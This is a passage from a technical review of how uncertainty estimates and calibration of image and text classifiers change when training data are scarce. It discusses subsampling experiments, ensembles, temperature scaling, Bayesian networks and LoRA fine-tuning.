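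| Classes | Training images per class | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | about 500 | 84.1% | 90.9% | 6.8 points |
| Reduced | about 50 | 39.6% | 72.8% | 33.2 points |

Confidence is 18 points lower on the reduced classes, but accuracy is 44 points lower, so confidence fell far too little. Part of the calibration gap may come from the imbalance, because a network trained on few examples of a class tends to predict the more common classes instead. The subsampling series avoids this problem because all classes shrink together.

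The overconfidence varies across test images. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, trained ensembles on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and sorted the test images by their distance from the nearest training image. They measured distance with a separate network trained without labels to recognize similar images. Entropy was higher for the more distant images, as it should be, but so was overconfidence. A smaller training set leaves more test images far from any training image.

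### How confidence grows while decisions stay the same

A classifier turns raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities. With two classes, only the difference $d$ between the larger and the smaller logit matters, and the confidence is

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The training loss on a correctly classified image is $-\ln c = \ln(1+e^{-d})$. Overconfidence then develops as follows.

1. The network finds weights that classify every training image correctly.
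2. The loss is still above zero, because no confidence is exactly 1. Multiplying all logits by a constant above 1 lowers it further.
3. Training therefore keeps increasing the logits. The larger logit stays the larger one, so no decision changes.
4. The logits for test images grow too, including those for images that the network gets wrong.

Suppose a network classifies all training images correctly but only 90% of test images, and has the same logit difference on every image.

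| Logit difference | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Calibration gap on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.33 | −2 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.42 | 8 points |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.80 | 10 points |

The training loss falls in every row while the test loss rises. The best difference for 90% accuracy is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. For 98% accuracy it is about 3.9, so a difference of 4 would suit a network that had learned from more data. We can't tell from the training images which difference is right, because the network classifies all of them correctly in both cases.

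The growth slows because the slope of the loss is proportional to one minus the confidence. If gradient descent changed $d$ directly with a constant learning rate, going from 4 to 8 would take about 60 times as many steps as going from 2 to 4. The final confidence therefore depends on the length of training. It also depends on weight decay, because large logits require large weights, so the logits grow further if the decay isn't increased after a swap.

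The optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the loss into weight updates, can also affect overconfidence. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) tracked calibration during training and found that an optimiser called Muon produced unusually large logit differences on the training images. Accuracy and confidence on those images were both near 100%, so calibration error was close to zero, but the networks were severely overconfident on test images. This fits the explanation above, although the finding concerns optimisers rather than training set size.

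Models can also be overconfident for reasons other than memorising the training set. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, is overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters. A model may therefore be somewhat overconfident even before the swap.

### A theorem about small samples

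Zhao and colleagues prove that a smaller sample can lower accuracy while confidence stays close to 1. Their classifier is linear and gives class 1 the probability

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a^\top x + b)}},$$

where the length of the weight vector $a$ is at most $R$. Training finds the exact minimum of the loss under that limit. The proof constructs a dataset with only three possible inputs and no label noise. Here $v$ and $u$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and $n$ is the size of the smaller sample.

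| Input | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ | $1/2$ | 1 |
| $-v$ | $1/2 - 1/(20n)$ | 0 |
| $v' = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ | $1/(20n)$ | 0 |

The rare input $v'$ points partly in the direction of $v$ but belongs to the other class, like a crossed seven that resembles a 4. A sample of $n$ examples leaves out $v'$ about 95% of the time. The classifier then learns only to separate $v$ from $-v$ and puts $v'$ in class 1 with confidence close to 1. A sample of $50n$ examples includes $v'$ about 92% of the time, and the classifier then gets all three inputs right.

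For any small $\varepsilon$, the theorem guarantees the following with probability at least 9/10 for each sample, provided that $R \ge 6\ln(50n + 1/\varepsilon)$:

- both classifiers have a confidence of at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every input
- the classifier from the small sample has an accuracy of at most $1 - 1/(20n)$
- the classifier from the large sample has an accuracy of 100%.

The published statement gives the large sample as $30n$, but the proof uses $50n$. With $30n$ examples, the chance of including $v'$ would be only 78%, too low for the stated guarantee.

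The theorem shows that this effect can occur, not that it is common or large. With $n = 1{,}000$, the guaranteed loss of accuracy is 0.005 percentage points. The weights must also be allowed to grow large. For $n = 1{,}000$ and a confidence of 99%, $R$ has to be about 65, which strong weight decay would prevent. Real datasets contain many rare kinds of input, so the losses could add up, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

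### What longer training does to a small-data model

Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, trained models on subsets of different sizes from the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and EMNIST. EMNIST has 112,800 training images of handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes. The smallest ImageNet subsets had about 2.3 training images per class. They repeated the main comparisons with 30 random seeds on the smaller datasets and five on ImageNet.

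Training used as many weight updates on every subset as on the full dataset. On ImageNet that was about 250,000 updates with 256 images each, so the network went through the smallest subset more than 27,000 times. Memorising the images could take only a few thousand updates, so the logits had plenty of time to grow afterwards.

From then on, the negative log-likelihood on held-out images became much worse, but the error rate stayed roughly flat. If longer training had made the networks choose the wrong class more often, the error rate should have risen too. Bornschein and colleagues conclude that the networks were mainly becoming "unduly confident".

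Results with temperature scaling support this conclusion. The researchers set aside a tenth of each subset and used it to adjust a single temperature during training, without changing the weights. A temperature can't change which class has the highest probability, yet adjusting it was enough to stop the negative log-likelihood from getting worse. The decisions still got slightly worse around when the training error approached zero, so stopping early could still help.

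Training with fewer updates doesn't necessarily prevent overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, so smaller subsets got fewer updates, but overconfidence still rose as the subsets shrank. They attribute the rise to the models' lower accuracy.

A single temperature also can't correct overconfidence that differs between groups of images. When Zhao and colleagues cut half of the CIFAR-100 classes to 5% of their images, ordinary temperature scaling improved calibration on the complete classes but made it worse on the reduced ones. A separate temperature for each predicted class generally improved both. But fitting 100 temperatures takes many validation images, which a small dataset may not have to spare.

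### Why averaging is not a complete cure

Averaging several networks can lower confidence only where they disagree. In the three-input dataset from the theorem, if the sample doesn't contain $v'$, all networks that reach the minimum end up with the same weights, whatever their random starts. They then all misclassify $v'$ with nearly full confidence, and so does their average.

An exact Bayesian model would do better because it would stay uncertain about the weight in direction $u$, about which the sample contains no information. Suppose that $b$ is zero and the prior is very broad, equally so in all directions. The data then require only that $a$ points towards $v$. In a quarter of the remaining directions, the weight along $u$ is negative enough to put $v'$ in the correct class. Each sampled classifier is almost certain of its answer, but their average gives the wrong class a probability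 of about 75%. The model still misclassifies $v'$, but with less confidence, so the user has some warning.

Deep ensembles of real networks do better than the linear example suggests, because different initial weights usually lead to different final weights. But the members share their architecture and training images, so they can still agree on the same wrong answer. In *Probabilistic Neighbourhood Component Analysis*, Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues (2020) trained networks on ten different samples of 100 labelled MNIST digits. A Bayesian neural network and a deep ensemble both gave many high-confidence answers on digits rotated by 60 degrees and on images of letters, more than the paper's own method did. This test combines scarce training data with distribution shift, so the result may not hold for ordinary digits. But in Valdenegro-Toro's subsampling series, most of the seven uncertainty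 methods were miscalibrated on the ordinary test set when the training set was small.

### How averaging changes calibration

Rahaman and Thiery's paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, shows that averaging can also lower confidence too much. For two classes, let $p$ be the predicted probability of class 1, and let $y$ be 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. The actual squared error is $(y-p)^2$, and the model's own probabilities imply an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. The difference between the two, averaged over all inputs, is

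$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\big].$$

It is positive for an overconfident model, zero for a calibrated one and negative for an underconfident one. For the average $\bar p$ of $M$ models,

$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\text{DC}(p_m) \;-\; \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m,k}\mathbb{E}\big[(p_m-p_k)^2\big].$$

The last term grows with the disagreement between the models. Suppose two models give class 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, which average to 0.8. The expected squared error is 0.16 for the average, compared with a mean of 0.15 for the two models. The actual squared error is 0.01 lower than the two models' mean, whichever class is correct. The average is more accurate and less confident, so DC falls by 0.02. This brings overconfident models closer to calibration, but makes the average underconfident if the models were already calibrated.

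An experiment with all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images shows both cases. The individual networks were overconfident before temperature scaling.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual networks | 70.8% | 9.8 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9 |
| Individual networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2 |
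| Average of the unscaled networks, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4 |

Scaling each network before averaging gave the worst calibration. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the averaged prediction. Fitting a single temperature shared by all members so that their average is calibrated worked about as well.

They also tested this order on small training sets. Their networks used mixup, which augments the training data by blending two images and their labels. For example, an image made of 70% of a 4 and 30% of a 9 gets a label that is 70% "4" and 30% "9". This keeps the logits from growing without limit, because full confidence would be wrong for the blended images. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mixup cut a single network's calibration error from about 21 percentage points to 7. The next table gives the calibration errors with mixup in percentage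 points, each averaged over 30 networks.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Single network | Average | Average, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 7.3 | 13.9 | 4.9 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 1,000 | 14.5 | 18.2 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 5.4 | 17.8 | 2.1 |
| Eye scans for diabetic retinopathy | 5,000 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

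Averaging improved accuracy on all five datasets but made calibration worse, because the averaged predictions were underconfident. The best temperature was below 1 in all of the paper's experiments, so scaling made these predictions more confident. The table includes only one small training size per dataset, so it doesn't show how calibration changes as data become scarcer.

Of the 1,000 available CIFAR-10 images, 50 were set aside for validation. A temperature fitted to so few images is unreliable. The calibration error after scaling had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across different validation sets.

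In a swap, the temperature applies only to the averaged prediction, so mutual information should still come from the unscaled ensemble members. Subtracting the members' average entropy from the entropy of the scaled average no longer gives the mutual information.

### When a model is not confident enough

Mixup and averaging cause underconfidence, and too few weight updates or wrong training labels can too. Zhao and colleagues gave random labels to 30% of the training images in half of the CIFAR-100 classes. On test images from those classes, accuracy was 68.9% and mean confidence was 62.7%. On the clean classes, accuracy was 76.8% and mean confidence was 78.1%.

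They explain this with a linear classifier that has unlimited training data and two possible inputs. If a fifth of the training labels are wrong, the confidence that best fits the training data is 80%. If the test labels are all correct, the classifier is right every time but still only 80% confident. With limited data, a large network could eventually memorise the wrong labels, and its confidence would then approach 100%. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with noisy labels in every class, validation accuracy peaked at epoch 61, before the network had memorised the wrong labels. With clean labels, it peaked at epoch 172.

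An underconfident model can look better calibrated after a swap even if its confidence doesn't fall when training data is scarce. Suppose its accuracy drops from 99% to 97% while its mean confidence stays at 95%. The calibration gap (confidence minus accuracy) then shrinks from −4 to −2 points. Conversely, an ensemble's expected calibration error might rise after a swap because its members disagree more and their average is underconfident, not because the ensemble is overconfident.

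### How closely overconfidence follows the size of the training set

Recent experiments don't all support the rule that less data means more overconfidence. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) did find a clear effect in a subsampling series with random forests, which average many decision trees. On an artificial dataset, an error measure for epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50, then levelled off. A series whose smallest training set is already large enough for the error to have levelled off would miss such an effect.

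*Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) compared training sets of different sizes for networks that estimate properties of the universe from images of distant galaxies. Four times as much training data produced no detectable reduction in overconfidence, though the paper doesn't rule out an effect from ten times as much or more. The MNIST swap changes the amount of data by a factor of six, which is between four and ten.

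*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports results for a text model fine-tuned on subsamples of different sizes. The calibration gap was 4.8 points with 5% of the training data and 6.6 points with all of it. Expected calibration error was highest with 10% of the data, at 9.6%, and lowest with 20%, at 4.1%. The model had pretrained weights and temperature scaling, both of which can change the usual pattern, and at the smallest size only 14 examples were available for fitting the temperatures. The differences between training sizes were about as large as those between random seeds, so a single run at each size could have shown a trend in either direction.

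## Which methods have responded to smaller training sets

Most common uncertainty methods report more uncertainty, on average, when the training set is small. But the increase is often too small to match the rise in errors, and some methods report almost no uncertainty on inputs far from the training data.

The experiments below trained models on subsets of different sizes drawn from the same dataset, except for a few comparisons between different datasets, which are noted where they appear. None of the experiments swapped the training and test sets.

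### Early series on images

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained networks on a quarter, half and all of each of two image datasets. On Make3D, which has 400 training images, the network estimates the distance to the object in each pixel. On CamVid, which has 367 training images of road scenes, the network assigns each pixel to one of 11 classes, such as road or sky.

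They measured epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, using 50 passes per image. For aleatoric uncertainty in the distance task, the network has a second output, the noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$, and training minimises

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac12\ln\hat\sigma^2$$

for each pixel, where $y$ is the true distance and $\hat y$ the predicted one. For a given error, this loss is smallest when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the squared error. The network therefore learns to predict a high variance where it tends to make large errors, for example on reflective surfaces, and nobody has to label the noise. The experiments used a version with absolute errors, which works in the same way.

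With $T$ dropout passes, the total variance of a prediction is

$$\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^2-\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat\sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

This is the regression counterpart of the entropy formula for classification. The table gives averages over all test pixels. NYUv2 is a set of indoor scenes that neither network had trained on. For CamVid, the aleatoric column is an entropy and the epistemic column is 1,000 times the variance of the logits.

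| Training images | Test images | Performance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make3D, a quarter | Make3D | error 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Make3D, half | Make3D | error 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Make3D, all | Make3D | error 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| CamVid, a quarter | CamVid | overlap 57.2% | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| CamVid, half | CamVid | overlap 62.9% | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| CamVid, all | CamVid | overlap 67.5% | 0.111 | 1.36 |
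| Make3D, a quarter | NYUv2 | not given | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Make3D, all | NYUv2 | not given | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| CamVid, a quarter | NYUv2 | not given | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| CamVid, all | NYUv2 | not given | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Epistemic uncertainty was higher with fewer training images on both Make3D and CamVid. With a quarter of the images, it was 2.8 times as high as with the full set on Make3D and 1.4 times as high on CamVid. The squared error on Make3D was 2.2 times as large, so uncertainty there rose roughly in proportion to error.

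Kendall and Gal describe aleatoric uncertainty as approximately constant. It shows no trend with training set size, but on CamVid it was at least 40% higher with half of the training images than with a quarter or all of them. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so it is unclear whether this difference is due to chance. If it is, the smaller differences in epistemic uncertainty on CamVid could be too.

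The results on NYUv2 are harder to interpret. Training on more road scenes slightly increased the epistemic uncertainty about indoor scenes, from 10.9 to 11.8. This needn't be a fault, because pictures of roads may contain little information about living rooms. But training on more Make3D images cut the uncertainty to a third. Without knowing the network's errors on NYUv2, we can't tell whether it had learned something about indoor distances or was becoming overconfident.

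The training sets are also larger than their image counts suggest. A quarter of CamVid is about 92 images, but at 360 by 480 pixels they contain some 16 million labelled pixels. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so these are worth far fewer than 16 million separate examples, but they still provide much more to learn from than a classifier would get from 92 images with one label each.

Valdenegro-Toro went down to much smaller sets. The series used Fashion-MNIST, which consists of pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, with nine sizes from 1 to 5,000 images per class and five random subsets at each size. It compared an ordinary network with six uncertainty methods:

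- Monte Carlo dropout
- DropConnect, which disables random weights instead of random units
- a deep ensemble of five networks
- variational inference with Flipout, a technique that makes training with random weights more stable
- DUQ, which measures how far an image lies from the centre of each class
- gradient-based uncertainty, which measures how strongly the network's weights would change if its own answer were used as the label.

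All the methods were less confident when trained on fewer images, as they should be, but most did not lower their confidence enough. They were well calibrated on the training images at every size, but miscalibrated on the test images when the training set was small. Deep ensembles and variational inference had the best calibration overall.

DUQ was the least confident method on small training sets, which Valdenegro-Toro considers a strength. However, its entropy peaked at around 50 images per class rather than at the smallest size, and its calibration error was erratic. Gradient-based uncertainty did worst. Below 250 images per class, it was miscalibrated even on its training images.

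Part of the problem with the gradient-based method may be how the experiment turned gradients into confidence. It rescaled the gradients to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the result from 1. If the rescaling covers the whole test set, the image with the largest gradient always gets a confidence of 0 and the one with the smallest gets 1, however many images the network has trained on, so the scores can't show whether uncertainty rose overall.

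The experiment has two other limits. It measured confidence and total entropy but not mutual information, so the rise in uncertainty could be partly aleatoric. Every network also trained for 100 epochs in batches of 64, which gives only 100 weight updates with one image per class, compared with about 78,000 with 5,000 images per class. Valdenegro-Toro reports that all models converged, but the networks trained on fewer images had fewer updates in which to increase their logits, which could explain some of their lower confidence.

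The result for variational inference is also weak evidence about the usual form of the method, because Valdenegro-Toro switched off the prior so that training would work at every training set size, and used random weights only in the output layer. Without the prior, nothing in the training objective widens the weight distributions when there are fewer images.

Another check in the series, which is easy to add to a swap, used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well uncertainty separates training images from test images. The area was high with few training images, because the networks were sure of the images they had seen and unsure of new ones, and it fell steadily as the training set grew. A model trained on only a few examples is probably overconfident if it is as sure of new images as of its training images.

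### A test with known probabilities

With real images, nobody knows the true probability of each class, so it is hard to say how uncertain a model should be. Grefsrud and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their own data, in which each example is a point in a plane. The angle is random, and the distance from the centre follows a different distribution for each of the two classes. The two distributions overlap heavily, but because both are known, so is the exact class probability at every point.

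They made two such datasets, trained on 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 points, and always tested on the same 10,000 test points. Four of their six methods use neural networks: a deep ensemble, a conflictual deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential deep learning. The other two are a Gaussian process classifier, which puts a probability distribution directly over smooth functions, and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates the density of each class's points across the plane. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted class probability.

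A model that has seen no data can serve as a reference point. Suppose that it estimates the probability of class 1 from $N$ examples, $s$ of which belong to class 1. With a Beta prior, a common distribution for an unknown probability, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat p=\frac{s+\alpha}{N+2\alpha},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N+2\alpha+1},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ pulls the estimate more strongly towards one half. With $\alpha=1$, every probability is equally plausible at the start, and the standard deviation with no data is 0.29. After one example of class 1, the estimate is 2/3 with a standard deviation of 0.24. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, a single example of class 1 gives an estimate of 1 with a standard deviation of 0, so the model is completely certain after one observation.

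The estimate is right on average over repeated samples only in the limit of $\alpha = 0$. A larger $\alpha$ protects against certainty based on one or two examples, but biases the estimate towards one half. This bias hardly matters with plenty of data, but with few examples a method can't avoid both bias and overconfidence.

The average uncertainty of evidential deep learning rose as the training set grew. For the other five methods, it fell or stayed constant on the ordinary test points. Grefsrud and colleagues say the finding on evidential deep learning applies only to the settings they tried, and that its uncertainties are hard to interpret on these data. They also note that Fellaji and colleagues found that ordinary deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout violated the data requirement too, so the better result here may depend on the task.

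A constant average isn't necessarily a failure in this experiment, because there may have been little epistemic uncertainty left to remove. The points have only two coordinates, and 250 of them already cover the central region well.

The way models were selected also makes the test easier than a real case of scarce data. The researchers trained each deep learning method 20 times and kept the run with the lowest loss on 5,000 validation points. At the smallest size, the training set had only 250 points, so the validation set was 20 times as large. Someone with only 250 labelled points in total could not have chosen the best run so reliably.

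### Inputs far from the training data

Grefsrud and colleagues also tested two sets of points far outside the training data. Almost all training points lie within about 30 or 20 of the centre, depending on the dataset. The nearer set lies at distances of 80 to 120, and the farther set at 700 to 1,000.

Far from the training data, a cautious model should return to a probability near one half, with a large standard deviation. The Gaussian process did so at every training size. The mixture model did so with little data, but its probabilities moved away from one half as the training set grew, which the researchers attributed to numerical errors or a flaw in the method. Most of the neural networks gave probabilities of nearly 1 and an uncertainty of about 0 with both 250 and 10,000 training points, so their uncertainty far from the data did not respond to scarcity.

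The likely cause is the ReLU, the most common unit in such networks, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A network of these units computes a function made of linear pieces. Beyond a certain distance in any direction, the function stays on a single piece, so the logits keep growing in proportion to the distance and the probability approaches 0 or 1. If all ensemble members approach the same extreme, their disagreement disappears too.

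The researchers tried to fix this by changing the networks' settings. Some network sizes and learning rates raised the uncertainty for distant points, but those networks had learned the ordinary task badly. Replacing the ReLU with a bounded activation function helped three of the four deep learning methods, but not consistently across datasets and training set sizes.

The networks' extreme confidence was justified at the outer edge of one dataset, where nearly all points belong to one class. Their predictions there matched the true probabilities almost perfectly, while the Gaussian process and the mixture model were too cautious and had worse calibration. But the networks gave similar predictions at the edge of the other dataset, where they didn't match the true probabilities. Their success on the first dataset seems to have depended on the data happening to continue the way the networks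 extrapolate.

In another test, both classes had the same distribution, so the correct probability was one half everywhere. Evidential deep learning was the only neural method that could return one half for points far from the training data. Its uncertainty for those points was still close to zero, so it did not reflect the lack of nearby data.

Results on images are more encouraging. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained models on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 MNIST images, with equal numbers of each digit. They compared an ordinary network with a Bayesian version, which they fitted by variational inference, treating the weights as independent and drawing 500 sets of them. They then tested the models on a mixture of digits and unfamiliar images from four sources: clothing, handwritten characters from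 50 alphabets, Japanese characters and letters in printed fonts.

The table shows how well uncertainty separated unfamiliar images from digits, measured by the area under the ROC curve (in percent) and averaged over the four sources.

| Training digits | Accuracy, ordinary / Bayesian | Entropy, ordinary network | Total entropy, Bayesian | Mutual information, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% / 92.6% | 46.8 | 85.8 | 86.7 |
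| 1,000 | 88.3% / 95.2% | 73.3 | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% / 97.9% | 79.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

The Bayesian network was better at every training set size, and its advantage was largest with 500 digits. At that size, the ordinary network did worse than the 50% expected by chance, mainly because it was usually more certain about an unknown handwritten character than about a digit. Its area for the characters was only 14.5%.

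Detection got worse with fewer training digits, but that doesn't necessarily mean the uncertainty was poor. A network trained on 500 digits should also be unsure of many ordinary digits, which makes them harder to separate from letters. The results don't include the average uncertainty on digits at each training set size, so they can't show how much the Bayesian network's uncertainty changed with less training data.

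The Bayesian network's advantage also may not be due to its treatment of uncertainty alone. The network used a tuned prior and was eight percentage points more accurate with 500 digits, and a more accurate network may separate digits from other images better whatever its uncertainty method. The paper reports one value for each combination, and its standard deviations measure variation across the four sources, not across training runs.

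Mutual information was much less useful in the second experiment, with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the Bayesian prior was built from these weights. Averaged over four sources of unfamiliar images, mutual information reached an area of 68.7%, compared with 91.2% for total entropy and 90.5% for the ordinary network's entropy. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the form of the prior, but the dataset, the network and the starting weights all changed together, so the cause is unclear. A check based only on mutual information would have missed most of this network's ability to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

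### Text models

In *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) compared eight models of two kinds in a subsampling series covering three languages. Some were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word, and the researchers trained these from scratch. The others were BERT models, transformers that relate all words of a text to each other, and these came pretrained on large amounts of text.

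| Language | Task | Training sizes | Unfamiliar test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Recognising what a user wants | 10,000, 12,500 and 15,000 | 1,000 voice commands outside the known categories |
| Danish | Finding names in news texts | 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 | 109 tweets |
| Finnish | Labelling parts of speech | 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 | 2,122 sentences from sources such as hospital records, forums and poetry |

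The subsets kept roughly the same sentence lengths and class proportions as the full data. The researchers measured the quality of the uncertainty but didn't report whether average uncertainty rose as the training set shrank. One of their measures was Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings, here of words by uncertainty and by loss. It is the share of word pairs in which the word with the higher uncertainty also has the higher loss, minus the share in which that word has the lower loss, ignoring ties. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

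The next table shows results for four models trained on all 4,000 Danish training sentences. The last column is the area under the ROC curve for telling tweets from news texts. Each value is the best among several uncertainty measures.

| Model | $\tau$ on news texts | $\tau$ on tweets | Area for detecting tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single LSTM | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| LSTM ensemble | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
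| BERT with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| BERT with a density model of its features | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The BERT models were much better than the LSTMs at distinguishing unfamiliar tweets from news, but within the tweets, their uncertainty was poor at predicting which words they would get wrong. The LSTMs' uncertainty predicted errors about as well on tweets as on news, with a similar $\tau$ for both, but it barely distinguished the two.

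With more training data, the BERT models got better at detecting unfamiliar texts, especially in Danish. But for the Danish tweets, the highest values of $\tau$ came from models trained on the fewest sentences. Ulmer and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that fine-tuning makes a pretrained model gradually lose features that would have signalled uncertainty.

The finding needs some caution because it is clearest in Danish, which had only 109 unfamiliar texts. The researchers saw weaker signs of it in the other languages. For whole sentences instead of single words, $\tau$ was negative for most of the Danish and Finnish models, so the result depends on the choice of unit. The training sets also covered a narrow range of sizes. The largest was four times the size of the smallest in Danish, twice in Finnish and one and a half times in English, compared with a sixfold change in an MNIST swap.

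When Ulmer and colleagues looked at individual sentences, they found that mutual information was generally low and most of the total uncertainty was aleatoric. If this holds for other text models, total entropy will hide most changes in epistemic uncertainty, as in the earlier linear regression example.

*JUCAL* measured the two parts separately. It used saved predictions from many language models that other researchers had fine-tuned on six text classification tasks, once with all the training data and once with a tenth of it. The models, which included GPT-2, BERT and T5, had 17 million to 770 million weights. It built ensembles of 5 or 50 models by repeatedly adding the one that most reduced the loss on validation data.

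The paper then adjusted each ensemble with two constants. If $f_m$ stands for the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f$ for their average, the adjusted prediction of that member is

$$p_m=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f+c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right),$$

where softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature. The constant $c_2$ moves the members further apart if it is above 1 and closer together if it is below 1, without changing their average logits.

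For example, suppose two members have logit differences of 1 and 3 in favour of the same class. Their confidences are 73% and 95%, and the mutual information is 0.07 bits. With $c_1=1$ and $c_2=2$, the logit differences become 0 and 4, and the confidences become 50% and 98%. Mutual information rises to 0.26 bits, while the aleatoric part stays at about 0.56 bits. An ordinary temperature can't raise mutual information this much while leaving the aleatoric part nearly unchanged.

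After this adjustment, the ensembles of 50 had lower epistemic uncertainty with the full training data than with a tenth of it on all six tasks, and the ensembles of five did on five of the six. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty usually did not fall systematically with more data. Theory predicts this pattern, and finding it on several tasks is more convincing than finding it on a single dataset.

However, the result applies to the adjusted ensembles. The constants come from minimising the negative log-likelihood on validation data, so some of the response to scarcity may come from $c_2$ rather than the models' original disagreement. Comparing mutual information before and after the adjustment at both training sizes would show whether it does.

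The adjustment also needs labels that someone with little data may not have, and the paper says that its calibration sets were rather large. Like a swap, the comparison has only two training sizes.

In the same paper, calibrated ensembles of five models trained on a tenth of the DBpedia data had a lower negative log-likelihood than any uncalibrated ensemble, including ensembles of 50 models trained on all the data. If a researcher calibrates the models for one training size but not for the other, the effect of calibration could therefore easily outweigh the effect of training set size.

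### Why a small fine-tuning set does not mean little knowledge

A language model fine-tuned on 100 examples has usually been pretrained on a very large amount of text. Its epistemic uncertainty should depend on everything relevant it has learned, not just those 100 examples.

The one-unknown model from the training section shows how much this can matter. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and pretraining acts like some number of earlier measurements of the same quantity.

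| Fine-tuning examples | No pretraining | Pretraining worth 10 examples | Pretraining worth 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.0100 |

The entries are the correct standard deviations of the estimate. With no pretraining, cutting the fine-tuning set to a tenth makes the uncertainty about three times as large. If pretraining is equivalent to 10,000 examples, the uncertainty rises by only 4%, so a method that reported almost no change would be right.

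How much pretraining helps depends on the task. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative may have learned most of what it needs during pretraining. For a model that sorts complaints into a company's own categories, pretraining helps with interpreting the complaints but doesn't cover the categories, so it may replace only a few training examples for that part of the task. The size of the fine-tuning set doesn't distinguish these cases, so the drop in accuracy is again the better guide to how much uncertainty should rise.

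The way people fine-tune large models can also keep uncertainty low for the wrong reason. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the pretrained weights as they are and adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA.$$

$B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $W$ and a rank-8 correction, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. A Bayesian version puts a probability distribution over the correction but usually treats $W$ as certain, so its uncertainty leaves out the possibility that the pretrained features are unsuitable for the new task. Ensembles whose members all start from the same pretrained weights have a similar limitation, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment by de Jong and colleagues.

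*Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence* (2025), a paper on LoRA, describes pretrained models as relatively well calibrated but says they often become overconfident after fine-tuning, especially when data are limited. This claim summarizes earlier research and does not come from a subsampling series. In one comparison, the paper's Bayesian version of LoRA halved the expected calibration error with about a tenth of the trainable weights.

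*C-LoRA* (2025) and *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) both tested fine-tuning on six common-sense tasks with Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. According to *Bayesian-LoRA*, the task with the smallest training set, WinoGrande-S, was also the most prone to overconfidence. That fits the idea that less data means more overconfidence, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. Separating the effects of size and difficulty would require comparing several training sizes on the same task.

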